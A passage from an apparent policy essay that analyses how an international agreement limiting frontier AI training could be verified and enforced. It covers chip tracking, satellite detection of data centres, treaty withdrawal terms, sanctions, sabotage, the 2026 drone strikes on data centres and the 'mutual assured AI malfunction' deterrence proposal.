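Inspectors would also have to find the chips that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located the data centres holding about 3 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, or 15%. It looked only for large sites, so a wider search would find more. It had also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, though not necessarily to a location. It attributed about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China, and the rest belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That is plausible, given Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents.

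Satellites can reliably find sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Such a site fits in a fairly small building but needs cooling towers, which few small buildings have. In the one public test that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a program searching satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

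Whether a small hidden site matters depends on where the agreement sets its limit. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, while two of the other proposals would set the limit at 10²⁷. The table uses Scher and colleagues' assumption that the chips run at about half speed.

| Hidden H100s | What might give the site away | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
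|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Its size and power lines | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers on a small building | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | Very little | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | Nothing visible from outside | 4 months | 320 years |

Someone with a single container of chips could break the stricter limit in four months, but breaking the looser limit quickly enough to be useful would require a site that satellites have a good chance of finding.

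That advantage would not last, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the number needed falls to a third every year. At that rate, abilities that take 10²⁷ operations today would need about a thousandth as many in six years:

10²⁷ ÷ 3⁶ ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁴

The agreement would then have to lower its limit to nearly the stricter one, or it would allow the models it was meant to prevent. Tracking new chips and watching declared ones would not become much harder, because inspectors deal with each chip individually. Hidden sites would become much harder to find, because the sites that mattered would be smaller and far more buildings would look like them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres in the world above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. They conclude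 that detection is the part of the system most likely to fail first.

A government could also hide a large site. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the largest would be difficult to conceal. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a country could in principle put 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed, but large training runs need constant hands-on repairs, which are very hard to do underwater. Satellite images would probably show the construction. Repairs would be easier in a disused mine, and a government could disguise the construction as mining.

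### What the draft superintelligence agreement would require

Scher and colleagues wrote their draft at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. They fear that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, would cause human extinction, and they want to halt its development until it can be made safe, which could take decades. Their limits are therefore very strict. The ban starts at 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the size at which California's, New York's and Illinois's laws begin to apply. DeepSeek's V3 model already exceeded the ban's limit. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. People could keep using most existing models.

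Every cluster of more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared data centre. The appendix sets out a timetable:

- Authorities would find clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day.
- They would find those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100.
- The smallest would take up to two years.

The main text is stricter than the appendix and gives governments 120 days to declare every cluster. The appendix seems more realistic, because small clusters are hard to detect.

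The tools would also take time to develop. Chips that could securely report their own activity to a distant inspector might be two to five years away, according to a 2024 estimate that Scher and colleagues still thought reasonable in November 2025. Once older chips were being tracked, a similar upgrade to them could perhaps take one or two years. Until then, data centres would need on-site inspectors or would have to shut down. An agreement signed in a crisis might therefore interrupt AI services that nobody considers dangerous.

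Governments could start testing some verification tools before they agree on any limit. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using export controls as a trial, for example by having an auditor direct a live video tour of a foreign data centre to confirm that its chips are still there.

The draft's weakest provision concerns surprise inspections. Either country could request one, and the inspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours. But every member of a council would first have to consent, and the council would initially consist of only the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, members have no right to refuse a surprise inspection, although none has yet requested one.

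In Gan's model, a pause becomes harder to maintain as both sides add computing power. The draft responds to this problem by letting the council cap the number of chips made each year.

### Could anyone check a ban on research?

A limit on training would gradually weaken if researchers kept finding more efficient methods, so Scher and colleagues would also ban some research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) lists 28 ways to check such a ban, from reviewing code to polygraphs. It also cites a finding that around half of the new methods used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3 took fewer than eight H100s to develop. The draft agreement would not monitor a cluster that small, so researchers could have developed around half of those methods on hardware that could legally go unmonitored.

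Some of what they discovered would be hard to use, however. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers on a secret project would eventually want a large data centre, and the biggest data centres would have inspectors. Scher suggests reviewing the code of every large training run for undeclared methods. That would stop a secret laboratory from applying its discoveries on monitored chips, but not on hidden chips.

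Governments could also monitor researchers. Scher thinks that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable models, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. He considers informants and ordinary intelligence work the best ways to find a secret project. Governments could offer informants rewards, and asylum for their whole families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010. But reporting a secret state project to a foreign government is much riskier than reporting fraud at a bank, because the engineer could be charged with espionage.

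Watching people will help less as AI takes over more of the research, because fewer people will be involved who might defect or feel guilty. Once AI can do most of the work, a secret project will need little more than chips, and Scher regards hidden data centres as the hardest problem. Even when these methods work, a government that monitors researchers' devices to enforce a treaty could use the same access to punish critics.

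### What nuclear inspectors can measure

Past arms control agreements suggest that inspectors can effectively monitor declared sites. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors spent 13 years outside a Soviet missile factory, where they could weigh and in some cases x-ray departing vehicles, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. The 1991 START treaty, which reduced long-range nuclear weapons, led to hundreds of inspections in its first few years. The IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, using over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

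The missile treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. They argue that AI has no comparable test, because researchers cannot yet examine a model's weights and reliably agree on what it will do.

Uranium and plutonium are also much easier to track than model weights, which anyone who has the file can copy. Inspectors can weigh nuclear material, and a country that gives some away has less left. Chips are the closest equivalent, because they are scarce and hard to make. But inspectors can tell from the purity of enriched uranium whether it is fit for a power station or a bomb, while a chip that has trained a banned model looks the same as one that has been answering everyday questions.

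Nuclear inspectors have also struggled with hidden sites. The IAEA learned about undeclared work in Iran and North Korea partly through intelligence from other countries. An AI agreement would rely on such intelligence at least as heavily, because a small data centre leaves none of the radioactive traces that a secret nuclear site can.

The Biological Weapons Convention may be a closer parallel. Its members have never agreed on a formal inspection system, partly because the same laboratory can make a vaccine or a weapon and because so many companies and universities do the research. Fujimoto and Benz expect military AI to be even harder to verify.

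### Why limits on use are harder to check

Training a large model takes many chips for weeks or months, but a copy of Kimi K3 runs on about 35 H100s. An inspector checking whether an army was using it to choose targets would have to find those chips and read what people asked the model.

Inspectors could in principle scan people's requests to AI models, as AI companies already do. Scher doubts that they could show the scanning covered everything, since a user can disguise a request or run the model on unmonitored chips. Scher and colleagues therefore want an agreement before models become capable enough for their use to be dangerous. Under a later agreement, inspectors would have to monitor how people use every capable model as well as whether anyone is training a new one.

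Limits on military use are the hardest to verify, because armies have good reason to keep their data centres secret. The draft agreement would allow less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, and it does not forbid armies to use existing models. A rule that a person must approve every strike would be almost impossible to check from a data centre, because the computers could record an approval whether or not anyone had considered the strike. Fujimoto and Benz suggest limiting the computing power available to military AI instead. They have not shown that more computing power makes such systems more dangerous, and they propose research to find out.

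### Would inspections give away secrets?

Governments have turned down inspections before because they feared spying. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to support a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but each one was also a chance to spy. Later that year the two countries banned tests everywhere except underground. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* argues that AI makes the problem worse, because the better analysis that helps inspectors detect cheating also helps them work out things they were not supposed to learn.

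The draft agreement would require a company that wanted to train a medium-sized model to show its code and data to the agreement's staff, who would pass information to the US and Chinese governments. It would also expose the locations of data centres, which would be useful to anyone planning an attack. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the risk of leaks but think the alternative is worse.

Inspectors can do their job without seeing everything. Under START, a country could cover a missile's warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Similarly, an AI could review a laboratory's code and report only whether it found forbidden research, although both governments would first have to trust that AI. Measuring power use and network traffic also reveals less than reading the data. These methods would protect information about a company's customers and training recipes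 fairly well, but they would do little to hide how much computing power a country has, because inspectors would be there to count it.

A less ambitious agreement would expose less. An article in War on the Rocks considers one that would require the United States and China only to declare training runs above a certain size and allow them to be monitored. Each would be warned of what the other was building, and neither would have to stop. But a country that expected a lasting advantage from being first would have little reason to give such a warning, and the United States is currently ahead.

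### How would the agreement end?

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) studied how earlier treaties handle withdrawal. None of the treaties he examined includes criteria for judging whether it has achieved its purpose. Most let a country leave if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests, and in practice each country decides for itself whether this has happened.

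| Agreement | How long it lasts | Notice needed to leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least 14 years | 2 years | Japan gave notice in 1934, and it ended in 1936 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | No end date | 6 months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | No end date | 3 months | Nobody has left, but Russia admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken it |
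| New START (2010) | 10 years, plus up to 5 | 3 months | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and it expired in February 2026 |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | No end date | 12 months | |
| Finke's proposal | 5 years, plus 2 | 4 months | |

Finke would have the parties spend the first five years setting up an organisation to propose conditions for safely lifting the limits. If they could not agree on conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it lapse. He recommends four months' notice for leaving because the fastest large data centre took about that long to build. If a country outside the agreement started building one, members could leave in time to stay ahead of it. But with a fixed end date, companies could spend the last months preparing to race again.

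Scher and colleagues worry more about members that leave to race ahead on AI. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Their draft agreement would therefore require a departing country to give up its large chip clusters, or make them permanently unusable, during its one-year notice period. A government leaving to build superintelligence would have no reason to comply unless the other members could force it to.

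## What could be done about a country that breaks or refuses a limit?

If a member of an AI agreement kept its chips and began training a forbidden model, the other members could stop selling to it or, at the extreme, bomb its data centres. Scher and colleagues propose starting with export controls, then adding sanctions and visa bans, and disrupting the AI project itself only if necessary.

Milder responses, such as sanctions, may be too slow. A country with 100,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10²⁷ operations in about four months, while sanctions on nuclear programmes have taken years to change a government's mind, and some never did.

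| Response | Who could do it | What it needs | How soon it would slow training | How the target could answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sales of chips and equipment | The US with Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands | Suppliers that act together | Months or years, because installed chips keep working | Smuggle, buy from Huawei, withhold minerals |
| End cloud access | Cloud companies and their governments | Knowing who the customer is | Hours or days | Use shell companies, or its own chips |
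| Trade and financial sanctions | Mainly the US and the EU | Many countries taking part | Years | Trade with others, impose sanctions of its own |
| Cyber sabotage | States with strong intelligence services | Secret access to the project | Hard to predict | Repair the damage, hack back |
| Physical attack | Armed forces that can reach the site | Its location, and willingness to risk war | At once | Rebuild elsewhere, strike back |

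### Cutting off chips

Washington already refuses to sell Chinese companies most of its best chips, so it cannot threaten to take those away. It could threaten to stop ASML servicing chipmaking machines already in China, or to end Chinese companies' rental of chips abroad, which ChinaTalk estimated at over a third of China's computing power in early 2026. But the US government is already restricting rentals, and Congress may soon restrict the servicing. Offering to relax some controls if China complies with an agreement might work better than another threat.

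If the United States broke the agreement, China could withhold rare earths and gallium. That pressure worked in 2025, when the United States suspended its Affiliates Rule. Neither country could expect help from the UN Security Council, because the other could veto it.

The United States and China would have much more power over other countries than over each other. Scher and colleagues think a limit binding only those two would fail within a couple of years, when the next developer caught up. But that developer would need chips, and few countries could manage without chips from either Nvidia, which is American, or Huawei, which is Chinese.

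Finke describes a faster method, in which the members of an agreement hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and any of them can halt it by withholding a key. Governments would have trouble trusting this arrangement, because a member could also withhold its key to win a trade dispute. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected "back doors" in the H20, a chip that China was buying voluntarily. Finke therefore assumes that governments will not have such keys and would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

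### What sanctions did to nuclear programmes

The Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme in December 2006, when Iran had a few hundred centrifuges for enriching uranium. By late 2013 it had about 19,000. Harsher American and European sanctions had by then cut Iran's oil exports by about half, and in 2015 it agreed to remove two thirds of its centrifuges. The United States left that deal in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions, and by 2021 Iran was enriching uranium closer to weapons grade than ever. North Korea has been under UN sanctions since its first nuclear test in 2006 and has carried out five more.

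These cases make sanctions look weaker than they are, because sanctions mostly fall on countries that had already decided they could bear them. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in 2014 that the threat of American sanctions works best on countries that depend on the United States, which tend to give up before sanctions begin. In the 1970s, the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan into abandoning weapons work.

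Unlike China, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates resemble South Korea in the 1970s, because they need American chips for AI and want good relations with Washington. Sanctions severe enough to stop a Chinese project would also hurt the countries imposing them, and even if they worked as well as they did on Iran, they would take years to end a project that could finish in months.

### How much time does sabotage buy?

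The best-known sabotage of a weapons programme is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant in 2009 and 2010. Journalists traced it to the United States and Israel, which have never officially acknowledged it. Iran had to replace about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges. American officials reportedly put the delay at 18 months to two years. Outside analysts doubted that estimate because Iran's output of enriched uranium soon recovered. Ivanka Barzashka, then at King's College London, pointed out in 2013 that Iran's capacity to enrich uranium grew during the attacks.

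A delay of 18 months would be three times the lead that American AI developers have over Chinese ones, but a few weeks would hardly matter unless two rivals were nearly level. Estimates of the delay Stuxnet caused vary about this widely, even though international inspectors were visiting Natanz and counting the centrifuges. A secret AI project would have no inspectors, so the saboteur might not know whether the attack had worked.

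Iran also retaliated. American prosecutors later charged Iranian hackers with attacks that disrupted the websites of dozens of American banks between 2011 and 2013.

### The data centres attacked in 2026

In September 2025, War on the Rocks' *Data Centers on the 21st Century Battlefield* described physical attacks on data centres as a high risk but without precedent. The first such attack came less than six months later, after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran.

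Drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in early March 2026, and a third drone came down close enough to one in Bahrain to damage it, according to ETV Bharat's *Drones Hit Amazon Data Centers, Facility In Gulf Amid US-Israel-Iran War* (2026). Water from the fire-fighting systems added to the damage. In April, Amazon's whole Bahrain operation went offline. Iran attacked the Bahrain operation again on July 21, saying that Amazon provided cloud services to American military intelligence, according to a CNN report in Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026).

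American and Israeli forces also hit data centres in Tehran linked to the Revolutionary Guard, according to UNN's *Data centers have become new strategic targets in the Middle East war*, which cites Bloomberg. In April, Iranian media reported a strike on a data centre at Sharif University that supports Iran's AI platform (News' *US, Israeli jets bomb artificial intelligence infrastructure in Iranian capital* (2026)).

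Amazon's sites were still offline in mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reported that Amazon then admitted it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or in one of its three UAE zones. Most customers had already moved their work to other regions.

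Russia and Ukraine began a similar exchange that autumn. After a Russian strike damaged a Kyiv data centre on September 23, Ukrainian drones hit five Russian sites between October 8 and 18, including three that belonged to the internet company Yandex (The Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow*). The Yandex sites held three supercomputers built with Nvidia chips (Mint's *Why are data centres modern wartime targets?*).

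Yandex restored most of its important cloud services within days by moving them to other Russian sites, but experts expected rebuilding to take months or years, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Ukraine tấn công các trung tâm dữ liệu Nga*. Russia has to import most of the equipment, and sanctions make that harder, a researcher told Politico, according to Antena 3's *De ce atacurile ucrainene asupra centrelor de date reprezintă o problemă gravă*. Export controls and bombing therefore reinforce each other, because the controls make destroyed equipment harder to replace. A country that could buy chips freely might replace a large data centre in as little as four months, the fastest anyone has built one.

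These attacks show that cheap drones can disable a data centre for months. They are weaker evidence that drones could stop an AI project, because none of the attackers was publicly trying to do that. An ordinary service can move to spare machines in another city, or in another country if it runs on a global cloud, as many Ukrainian services do (Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russian data centers, disrupting Russian apps and services*). A large training run is harder to move because it needs thousands of idle, connected chips, but its developer can keep copies of the partly trained model elsewhere and resume from the latest one.

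International law would not support bombing a data centre just because a country had broken an AI agreement. The UN Charter allows force only in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval, and training a model is hard to describe as an armed attack. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 to stop a suspected weapons programme, the Council condemned it unanimously. The bombing also partly backfired, because Iraq then started a larger programme in secret.

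### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of such attacks to prevent a race. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They argue that one country's bid for superintelligence would endanger its rivals whether or not it succeeded. If the country controlled the AI, it could dominate them, and if it lost control, everyone would be in danger. Rivals would therefore rather disable the project than wait, and a government that expects this has little reason to start one.

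They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals would begin with spying and go on to secret sabotage, open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or their power plants, and finally wider hostilities. The three think that physical strikes would probably be unnecessary, and that the great powers are already in this situation without having negotiated it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the institute behind the draft superintelligence agreement, also describes how mutual threats of sabotage may come about by default.

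Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that governments keep the standoff stable by telling one another which actions would bring which response, building large data centres far from cities, and accepting inspections so that nobody attacks a site that only runs chatbots. They also suggest that governments agree not to put their largest AI projects in bunkers, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles. They estimate that building underground would take three to five times as long and push the cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars.

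The war has given governments a separate reason to harden data centers. The UAE is considering dispersed, underground and blast-resistant sites for a major AI project, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. It wants protection from Iran, but the same measures would make the threat of sabotage less convincing.

### Would the threat work?

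For deterrence to work, a government planning a bid has to believe that its rivals would see the project in time, be able to stop it and be willing to do so. Gan's model of a joint pause gives a rough idea of how strong that belief must be, since cheating there stops being worthwhile at about a 32% chance that rivals respond in time. If the government thinks each of the three conditions is 70% likely, given the ones before it, the chance that all three hold is

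0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34

which is barely enough. At 50% each it is about 13%, and the bid looks worth trying. A harsher punishment would help less than one might expect. If sabotage left the cheater with nothing at all, the necessary chance in Gan's model would fall only to 22%.

Critics have disputed all three conditions. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two AI policy researchers, argued in 2025 that mutual sabotage probably would not work. Progress towards superintelligence, unlike a nuclear launch, is gradual and partly invisible, so a rival might not know when to act. They also doubted that sabotage would be quick or complete enough. David Abecassis, who worked on the draft superintelligence agreement, argued that governments would have to set their red lines much earlier than Hendrycks and colleagues suggest. If rivals wait until AI is doing AI research by itself, they may have too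 little time to respond.

Three researchers at RAND, an American think tank, objected to the nuclear comparison. Under mutual assured destruction, a country threatens to retaliate after an attack, but under MAIM it threatens to attack first because of something its rival is building. The rival could respond as it would to any other attack. A government that feared such a strike might also hurry or hide its project.

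Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered critics in an article later in 2025. They argued that deterrence does not need perfect information or exact red lines, since nuclear powers have managed without either, and that a project employing thousands of people is hard to hide from foreign spies. The original paper had dismissed a voluntary halt as unworkable, arguing that states would break a treaty that was not backed by the threat of force.

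That last point is the strongest part of their case, because Scher and colleagues' treaty also relies on disruption as a last resort. The critics are more convincing on timing, because spies can find a data centre the size of Colossus 2 but would have more trouble learning that researchers inside it had made a breakthrough. Each side would also have to judge whether the other would risk a war between nuclear powers over a suspicion.

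The war in Ukraine offers a small test of mutual restraint. A pro-war Russian blogger quoted by The Kyiv Independent described attacks on data centres as an informal red line, which he said Russia had crossed first. If he is right, both sides held back for more than four years although each could reach the other's sites. That ended when Russia, whose offensives were failing, looked for new ways to pressure Ukraine. Russia crossed the line even though, by one estimate, around 80% of its own data centres are in and around Moscow, within range of Ukrainian drones.

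### Who deterrence leaves out

MAIM depends on each side being able to hurt the other and having a lot to lose. Most small states cannot sabotage an AI project in Texas or Inner Mongolia, so they could not deter the United States or China from pursuing one, although they would suffer if it went wrong. The great powers could still coerce small states, and the milder methods would often be enough because small states depend on imported chips. Hendrycks and colleagues worry more about small "pariah" states, whose leaders may not weigh the risks as a superpower would. Iran attacked American companies' property even though it knew this would bring retaliation.

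A company has no territory of its own, so bombing its data centre in Malaysia would be an attack on Malaysia. The sensible first step is to ask the Malaysian government to close it. Deterrence would matter only if the host government protected the company, and the threat would then be against that government.

Criminal and terrorist groups are the hardest to deter. They have no large project to sabotage, and their victims may never learn who they are. A group running Kimi K3 on 35 rented H100s shares a building with thousands of honest customers, and a strike would hurt those customers more than the group, which could rent again the same day. Some groups would also welcome the chaos that a government would fear. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want to limit what such groups can obtain rather than rely on deterrence. They propose tracking advanced chips as closely as enriched uranium, protecting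 the weights of powerful models from theft and building in safeguards against misuse. Kimi K3's weights are already public, so for that model only chip tracking could still help.
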